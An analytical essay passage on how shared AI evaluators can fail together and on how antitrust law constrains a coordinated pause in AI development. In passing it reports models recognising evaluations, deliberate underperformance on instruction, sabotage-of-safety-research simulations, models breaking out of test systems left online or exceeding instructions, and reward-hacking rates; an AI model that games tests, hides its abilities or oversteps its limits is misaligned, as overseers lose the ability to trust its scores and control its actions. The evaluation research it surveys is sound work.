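| AISI | GPT-5.5 (cyber); GPT-6 Astra (alignment) | Claude Opus 4.6 (alignment); Claude Opus 5 (cyber) |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.5 (sandbagging); GPT-6 Astra (deception and sabotage) | Claude Opus 4.6 (alignment) |
| Irregular | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (cyber) | Several models (cyber) |
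| METR | GPT-5 (catastrophic risks, including automated research) | Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 (automated research) |
| CAISI | GPT-5.5 (cyber) | – |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra (biology) | – |
| Andon Labs | – | Claude Opus 4.6 (alignment) |

A dash doesn't mean the tester has never worked with that company. The overlap extends beyond these two developers, since AISI also tests Chinese open-weight models.

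Developers share tests as well as testers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 on three tests of hacking skill: ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. OpenAI ran the first two on Astra, and Irregular ran the third. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. It reports results for four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and AISI later ran its suite of such simulations on Astra.

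The overlap matters most for inability arguments that developers still make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model can't do enough to help make novel biological or chemical weapons and is far from replacing the company's researchers. After its own testing, METR agreed with Anthropic about automated research in June and again in September. OpenAI made a similar claim about Astra in September but dropped it for Astra's successor in November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

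### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose three developers each claim that their model is too weak to cause a certain harm, and each claim has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each developer's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a flaw in a test they all use. That cause alone makes all three wrong 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 10 per cent). In this example of correlated failure, each claim is as reliable as before, but all three are about 30 times as likely to be wrong at once.

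| | Independent errors | 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim is wrong | 27% | 23% |
| All three claims are wrong | 0.1% | 3% |
| A second developer's claim is wrong, given that the first one's is | 10% | 35% |

The first row supports sharing evaluators. When errors tend to occur together, there are more occasions on which nobody is wrong. An attacker needs only one dangerous model that everyone believes is harmless, so sharing an evaluator could slightly lower the risk of misuse.

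The drawback is that nobody has a reliable second opinion. A regulator who sees three matching results may take them as three pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. A company that learns of an error in a rival's evaluation should also recheck its own, because the chance that it contains an error too may have more than tripled, by the figures in the last row.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

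Hiring separate evaluators doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. This works very well if the teams make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

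Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections justify launching an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

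Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to make the same mistake. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult,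 the answers were surprisingly similar.

The experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that other programs might behave differently. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused the critics of misdescribing it. The original conclusion was only that several versions may still help, but by less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

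Butler and Finelli at NASA went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, where they argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. A developer that wants to show a yearly risk below one in ten million has the same problem, because nobody can run enough evaluations to find out how often two evaluators miss the same rare danger.

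AI evaluators probably have more in common than those students did. The students couldn't discuss their work, whereas evaluators can read one another's papers and often run the same tests.

### Weaknesses that tests have in common

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. In May 2026 METR said that the tasks it then had could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

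Any developer that uses such a suite to argue that its model can't automate research will lose that support once the model completes nearly all the tasks. Several developers could reach that point within months of one another.

Some tests contain plain mistakes. OpenAI found these in tests it had used:

| Test | Flaw | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in browser software) | The public grading program couldn't reliably trace an attack to the flaw behind it | Too low |
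| OPQA (AI self-improvement) | Nobody could have solved some of the problems under the test conditions | Too low |
| ExploitBench | Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training | Too high |
| A test of protein binding | The name of a setting revealed that only one answer was correct | Too high |

A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may lead a developer to rely on a false inability argument rather than give up a sound one. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, publicly reported flaw and succeeded with that. Anthropic also uses ExploitBench, so its scores could have the same problem if its models were trained on the same reports.

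OpenAI has also retired two older cyber tests because its models had become too good for them. It suspects its models are also too good for two of its four main tests of whether a model could help novices with biological weapons.

Another common weakness is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use even when its reasoning doesn't mention it.

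A model's ability to recognise tests mainly weakens claims about how it behaves. It weakens an argument that the model is unable to do something only if the model performs worse on purpose when it notices a test. Astra can do this undetected when OpenAI tells it to, but that isn't evidence that it does so on its own. A second evaluator may not help with test recognition, since a model that recognises one simulation may well recognise another.

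An evaluator can also set up a sound test badly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found three break-ins, involving three different models, among 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left test systems connected to the internet. Irregular also tests OpenAI's models, so a faulty set-up by Irregular could affect more than one developer. For its work on Astra, Irregular reported using sandboxes without public internet access.

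This was a failure of containment, so it doesn't show that the models' scores were wrong. It still affected the evidence, because Anthropic then halted outside cyber evaluations for several weeks. If several developers stopped using the same evaluator at once, they would all be short of new results.

### Losing several arguments on one day

Suppose four developers rely on the same test of whether a model can do AI research without help. A score of 60 or more would mean that the model might be able to. The evaluator then discovers that its grading program has been rejecting a third of correct solutions.

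| Developer | Reported score | Corrected score | Argument after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 67.5 | Lost |
| B | 48 | 72 | Lost |
| C | 42 | 63 | Lost |
| D | 30 | 45 | Still stands |

A, B and C have lost their inability arguments on the same day, although no one has changed a model. D keeps its argument because its safety margin was large enough to cover the error.

Epoch's figures suggest that the leading developers reach a given level of ability weeks or months apart, but a flaw in a shared test can make them lose their safety arguments at the same time. If the flaw is discovered after the models are on sale, the developers can no longer postpone the release and would have to restrict the models, add safeguards or withdraw them.

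In one respect, companies would find it easier to act together after such a discovery, because they would all get the same news at the same time from a body they already trust, and none would have to admit a problem first. They might also regain their safety arguments at the same time if the evaluator corrected the test and the new scores were reassuring. But A, B and C could still disagree about what to do while they looked for better evidence.

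A developer with several unrelated tests is less exposed to a fault in any one of them. If one of OpenAI's four tests for novices turned out to be faulty, the company would still have the other three. That protection fails if the tests share a weakness, for example if the model recognises them all as tests.

Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because, it said, recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain. The incidents went back to April, so the increase mostly reflected what Anthropic had learned by August.

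### Why developers still share evaluators

If every developer had its own evaluator, outsiders couldn't easily compare the results. The best evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and open-weight developers have similar cyber capabilities comes from UK AISI, which tested their models on the same simulated attacks. AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it can also follow trends across companies and years.

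Expertise is scarce too. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts just to measure how well people do on one of its tests, and it would be wasteful for each developer to repeat that work. Testers also improve with practice. OpenAI says those who return for several launches learn its safeguards and refine their attacks.

A shared evaluator can carry lessons between companies that don't talk to each other. AISI designed one of its tests for Astra after models had attacked real open-source software projects. During this test, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted genuine inaccuracies. AISI was wary of concluding that Astra attacked only because it knew nothing was real, since in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. An evaluator that had worked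 only with OpenAI might not have known about those incidents.

These advantages depend on each developer giving the evaluator enough access and freedom. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. When METR reported on GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which METR said was not true of any of its other published reports. Two reports from the same evaluator aren't fully comparable if only one needed the developer's approval.

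### Reducing correlated failure

Adding a second evaluator makes it less likely that a danger will be missed. If each evaluator misses a danger 10 per cent of the time, and independently, both will miss it 1 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of each evaluator's misses have a common cause, both will miss it about 3.5 per cent of the time. A third evaluator lowers this to about 3 per cent, and further ones barely help. A second evaluator is therefore worth having, but after that it is better to reduce the common cause than to add more evaluators who share it.

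Gray Swan offers a kind of second opinion through its public tracker, which compares many developers' models. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports Gray Swan's results for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the assigned task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. If other evaluators' graders miss reward hacking, a shared test could overstate the performance of some developers' models far more than others'. Gray Swan's independence is limited, though, because it has also tested prompt injection for OpenAI and developed safety tests with Nvidia.

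Using different methods probably does more to keep developers from losing their safety arguments at the same time than using evaluators with different names. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their models can't yet give experts the help they would need to create a novel biological threat, but they rely on different evidence. OpenAI asks its models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished, and Astra fell short of the provisional pass mark on all four tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, recounts that Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work on a problem with Mythos 5.2, then had graders assess their reports. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

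A single faulty grader couldn't undermine both claims, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two passes on the same test would be. But they share a weakness, because both depend on experts' guesses about which results would be alarming. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company hasn't said what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a dangerous model in advance. In June, Anthropic had called its judgment about novel weapons "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

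One evaluator can also use several methods. After testing individual models, METR twice agreed with Anthropic that the models were not speeding up research unusually. But when METR studied the company from the inside, it estimated that progress had roughly doubled. That estimate concerned a different internal model, so it doesn't prove the earlier tests wrong. Thezvi, who thinks the two models are close in ability, argues that Anthropic could no longer be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold.

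The easiest remedy is for evaluators and developers to publish their failures. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways a part and its spares could fail together and redesign accordingly, rather than relying on spares alone. AI evaluators could do the same if each report of a flaw included the version of the test, the models affected and whether their scores were too high or too low. OpenAI did part of this when it improved the grading for SEC-bench Pro and told the maintainer, so that other users could correct their scores.

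One obstacle is that a detailed report can leak a test's contents into the training data of future models, so evaluators may need to tell one another privately before they tell the public. Another is that an evaluator that depends on developers for access has a reason to keep its mistakes quiet. Developers could remove some of that temptation by requiring prompt disclosure in every contract, including to the evaluator's other clients. Several companies would then be more likely to lose a safety argument on the same day, but only because the argument was already unsound.

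## How antitrust law bears on a joint pause

Suppose a shared evaluator tells three developers on the same day that their inability arguments have failed. Each can withdraw its own model without asking anyone. But if the three agree to keep their models off the market until June, they may be breaking US antitrust law, even if their only aim is to prevent a catastrophe. A developer in a stag hunt wants its rivals to promise to stop, and antitrust law makes that promise legally risky.

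### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The section also requires an agreement between at least two parties, so a company that decides alone to stop selling something hasn't broken it.

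Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. The court doesn't ask whether such an agreement did any harm in the particular case, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the ways an agreement helps competition against the ways it hurts it.

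An agreement to delay products can count as restricting output even if nobody mentions prices. Suppose A, B and C would each have released a better model in March, but they agree to wait until September. For six months, customers can't buy the better models from any of them. Each company can wait without losing customers to the other two, which makes a joint pause attractive to developers but also makes it look like a cartel.

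According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable.

Which test a court would use is open to some argument. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football. The Supreme Court declined to condemn the colleges' limits on televised games outright, because teams must agree on some rules to have a game to sell, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers would have a harder time arguing that they need to cooperate, since each can make and sell a model without the others.

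Federal agencies, state attorneys general and customers can all sue over an antitrust violation, and the Justice Department can also prosecute. Private plaintiffs who win can normally recover three times their loss. If a three-month delay made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 10 million people, they would lose $60 million and could recover $180 million. A company with billions in revenue could pay that, but its executives might worry more about a criminal case, which can end in prison. Prosecutors would probably hesitate to bring criminal charges over a public, well-documented safety pause.

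### The engineers' safety defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against one another on price. A client had to pick an engineer before discussing fees. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, which might make their bridges and buildings dangerous to the public.

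In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competitive bidding among engineers would endanger public safety. It held that under the rule of reason a court looks only at how an agreement affects competition, so competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that "competition itself is unreasonable". The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", and that only Congress could create one.

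The case for a joint pause is uncomfortably close to the engineers' defence. In both, competition pushes careful people to cut corners, and the people harmed include some who bought nothing. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision against the engineers arguably prevents courts and agencies from counting greater safety as an offset to lost competition.

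The engineers' rule was also much broader than a good pause would be. It applied to every project, had no end date and didn't depend on any evidence of danger. A pause could start after a failed test and end when developers had adequate protections. These limits would help if a court asked whether the companies had gone further than necessary, but they may not be enough, because the Supreme Court objected to the type of justification as well as the rule's breadth.

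Developers would do better to argue that cooperation improves competition. A hospital choosing between models can't easily tell which is safest. If developers agree on a reliable test, the hospital can compare the models, and the developers have a reason to compete on safety. The Court left room for professional rules that promote competition in ways like this. The argument is good for a common test but much weaker for a long halt, during which the hospital gets no new models to compare.

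A later case makes a joint stop even harder to defend. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. Better pay might have meant better representation, but the Court condemned the boycott outright. The comparison isn't exact, because the lawyers stood to earn more from their boycott, whereas a pause would cost developers sales. Critics of Anthropic would say that the leading developers also stand to gain from a pause, by keeping their lead.

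### The carmakers who delayed pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing devices to reduce air pollution. According to the complaint, the carmakers agreed in 1961 to delay installing one device outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have installed it a year earlier. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers were able to install their own on the 1966 models.

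The companies settled that autumn without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing. The consent decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about the technology, and it required them to license existing patents royalty-free. The case has little weight as a precedent because no court decided whether the allegations were true, but it does show what kind of conduct enforcers will challenge.

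A pause on dangerous AI appears to be the reverse of this case, because the carmakers delayed the safety equipment and kept selling the cars. The resemblance is closer in two situations. If one developer had a better misuse filter ready in March and agreed to hold it back until its rivals could match it in June, its conduct would be similar to what the carmakers allegedly did. And if developers agreed to resume work only when all of them were ready, a company with good safeguards would have to wait for the slowest. A version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme that let each company resume as soon as it reached the safety thresholds would avoid this second problem.

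The carmakers presented their joint programme as cooperation in the public interest. A judge who knows that history might reasonably ask whether each developer is free to exceed the common standard.

### Cooperation ranked by legal risk

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation between developers if anyone challenged it. The table ranks the main forms from least to most legally risky, based largely on his analysis. The order in the middle is approximate because the risk depends heavily on the details.

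| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pauses | Very low | No agreement | Private talks about when each company will stop or restart |
| Sharing vulnerability data | Low | Enforcers have accepted similar sharing in cybersecurity | Including prices, customers or launch plans |
| Common tests | Low | Joint testing is a recognised kind of research | Access to unreleased models that reveals a rival's plans |
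| Safety standards | Low to moderate | Courts weigh a standard's effects | A standard that newcomers can't meet, or that limits how safe a product may be |
| A pause triggered by a shared auditor | High | One company's failed test stops another's work | Discretion for the companies over when the rule applies |
| A pausing agreement | High | Competitors promise to limit development and supply | No clear trigger or end date |
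| Agreed release dates | Very high | Competitors decide together when to compete | Dates unrelated to any safety finding |

Sharing information can raise antitrust problems if outsiders don't get it. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) describes Project Glasswing, the consortium through which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. An April 2026 analysis argued that the arrangement could violate section 1. Members had a powerful model that their competitors couldn't use. Anthropic had a good security reason to keep the group small, but a company left out might still have a complaint.

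Common tests also carry more antitrust risk when they cover unreleased models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Testing a rival's unreleased model would give earlier warning of danger, but it could also reveal roughly what the rival was about to launch. Using an outside evaluator is a sensible solution, as long as it shares the safety findings and keeps the launch plans confidential.

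A shared auditor seems to raise more antitrust concern once companies promise to act on its findings about one another. Felstead thinks the companies could make a respectable argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left no discretion. But the arrangement would still restrict one company's output because of something another company's model did.

OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project and start helping it is another borderline case. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But to help, it would have to agree on terms with the other project, and the two might then have an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

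Independent pauses are easier to defend when developers lose their safety arguments at the same time. Courts don't infer an agreement just because competitors behave alike, but they become suspicious when a company acts against its own interest in a way that would make sense only if its rivals had promised to do the same. A developer that stops because its own tests have crossed a threshold in its published policy has an obvious reason of its own. If three developers have such reasons in the same month, their pauses that month are weak evidence of an agreement. A developer that has no such threshold and stops the day after a phone call from a rival would find it harder to show that it acted independently.

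Public promises to stop "if the others do" are legally riskier. A company that makes one hasn't necessarily agreed to anything, but if two rivals respond with matching promises, a plaintiff can describe the exchange as an offer and two acceptances.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei recognized the legal problem when he called for pacing in September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". His essay also said that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Permission to talk is a smaller request than permission to coordinate, because developers could discuss safety for months without agreeing to slow down.

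The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. He meant that the leaders were asking for protection from competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, said existing laws dealt with dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI.

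Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering updating federal guidelines on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI threats. Woodward offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, and said on 17 September that none had asked for a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

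These officials' views on tests and threat information are well supported, but they don't settle whether developers may jointly slow down. According to Mondaq, the 2014 cybersecurity statement Woodward alluded to covers technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It doesn't cover competitors' discussions of release dates or the pace of development. Kanter's confidence also depends on the claim that each company can make its products safe by itself, which is one of the main claims that advocates of joint restraint dispute.

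Ferguson's worry about moats is much like the regulatory capture objection. It applies better to a stop imposed on everyone than to one that leaves followers free to catch up. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology firms shared his concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request "a ruse".

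Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This would allow much more than a waiver for conversations. The report also makes Woodward's remark about an empty diary poor evidence of how the companies behaved later in the autumn.

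### The September lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

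The complaint relies heavily on the events of 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began months earlier and cite the July letter from employees of rival developers. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

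The plaintiffs' central argument is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This is very nearly the holding in *Professional Engineers*. If they can prove an agreement, they have a serious case.

An agreement looks difficult to prove on the public evidence. Neither Amodei nor the rivals who backed him set a limit or a date, and Anthropic and Google went on releasing models that autumn. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar conduct by competitors.

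Under section 1 the agreement itself is the offence, whether or not the companies carry it out, so the later releases don't settle the matter. But private plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, and it is hard to see what subscribers lost while the companies kept releasing better models. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be what the companies said in private. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Plaintiffs would certainly want to see the emails about that work, though it may have been entirely lawful.

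The case has so far moved only on procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in late October opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other companies and invoke arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company split off from the case, which was then still a proposed class action. That ruling doesn't settle whether a safety pause would be legal.

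### Legal routes to a joint pause

| Route | Could it cover a joint pause? | Protection against private suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Possibly, for one specific plan | None directly | The Justice Department may decline to give a view |
| Agency guidance | Doubtful; it suits testing and information sharing better | None directly, though courts may find it persuasive | The agencies can withdraw it |
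| Statutory exemption | Yes, if Congress includes pauses | Yes, within its terms | Congress must pass it, and most experts the Chamber consulted dislike the idea |
| Supervised agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly | A defence for action under the agreement | The president must want it |
| Government mandate | Yes | Companies that obey the law don't violate antitrust law | The government must decide on a limit and impose it |

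A business review letter is the easiest option to request. A company describes what it plans to do, and the Justice Department says that it doesn't intend to sue, says that it will, or declines to answer. Even in a favourable letter, the department states only its present intention, and customers or a state attorney general could still sue. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

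Guidance would help more companies at once. From 2000 to 2024, the two federal agencies had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These included "safety zones" for some collaborations, such as those whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, or joint research projects for which at least three independent research efforts could substitute. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to aicentral, they asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one at the time of its report.

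The old antitrust safety zones would have been little use for a joint pause. A pause works better when more of the leading developers join it, but the participants would then hold most of the market and few independent research efforts would remain outside, so the pause would be less likely to qualify.

Congress has created partial protection before. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge many joint research projects by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can reduce their damages from triple to actual losses. In the earlier example, $180 million would become $60 million. Felstead thinks the Act would probably protect joint design of red-team tests, but the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. He proposes a narrow amendment to cover pauses that respond to a specific safety trigger, last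 for a limited time and go through a transparent, reviewable process.

In 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted a different exemption, which would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce a frontier model risk. Felstead favors it, but it resembles the cybersecurity exemption that Congress passed in 2015. Neither clearly covers a promise to stop, so developers might still be unable to agree on a pause even with this exemption.

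Most of the experts the Chamber consulted rejected a formal exemption, but many thought guidance or prompt business review letters would be useful. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had shown that their incentives didn't keep people safe.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a less familiar route, lets the president consult industry and arrange voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence. Participants get a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

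A pause to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack might qualify. It would need the support of an administration whose president thinks slowing down would help China, and any company could decline to join. Informal approval from the White House wouldn't be enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. For the same reason, the White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't authorise its signatories to agree on release dates, although they promised to meet and set standards.

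A government mandate to pause gives companies the clearest protection from antitrust liability, because each company answers to the government and needs no agreement with its rivals. The AI safety bills now before Congress would have to become law before they could provide that protection.

An American exemption wouldn't protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress; consumers must get a fair share of the benefit; every restriction must be indispensable; and the agreement must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop selling their least efficient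 models, partly because society would benefit from lower pollution. A pause limited to the most dangerous models might qualify for similar reasons, but a general halt by every leading developer would have difficulty meeting the last condition.

### Law, uncertainty and unwillingness

Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to an agreement between developers to pause or to fix release dates. Such an agreement restricts output, and the existing protection for joint research excludes it. The Supreme Court has also rejected a safety defence very like the one developers would use. No court has ruled on an AI safety pause, and developers would have an arguable defence for a short pause with an independent auditor. But a careful lawyer would still advise them not to sign without help from the government.

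For tests, standards and threat information, the obstacle is mostly legal uncertainty, and it seems smaller than the developers sometimes imply. Anthropic asked for clearer antitrust guidance in 2024, and the government then withdrew its existing guidance. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division was monitoring collaboration between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). That could make a company nervous, but OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about threats. Altman said OpenAI could begin without an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

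Developers' unwillingness to pause is harder to measure. Antitrust law has never stopped a developer from pausing alone, yet Anthropic waits much less time before using a new model to build the next one than it wants the law to require. Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown in principle, so an antitrust waiver wouldn't bring Meta in. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work in 2026 at a real sacrifice, and companies sought an antitrust exemption in Washington. A developer that would stop only if its rivals did too may be sincere when it says it needs an agreement.

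An exemption would therefore remove a real barrier, but there is little reason to expect a joint pause soon afterward, because the developers haven't settled what they would pause, what would trigger it or who would decide when it ended. They could write those terms down and submit them to the Justice Department for a business review without waiting for Congress. If the department threatened to sue over a narrow plan with a clear end date, that would be strong evidence that antitrust law was the obstacle. The developers could blame the law much less convincingly if they couldn't agree on a plan to submit.
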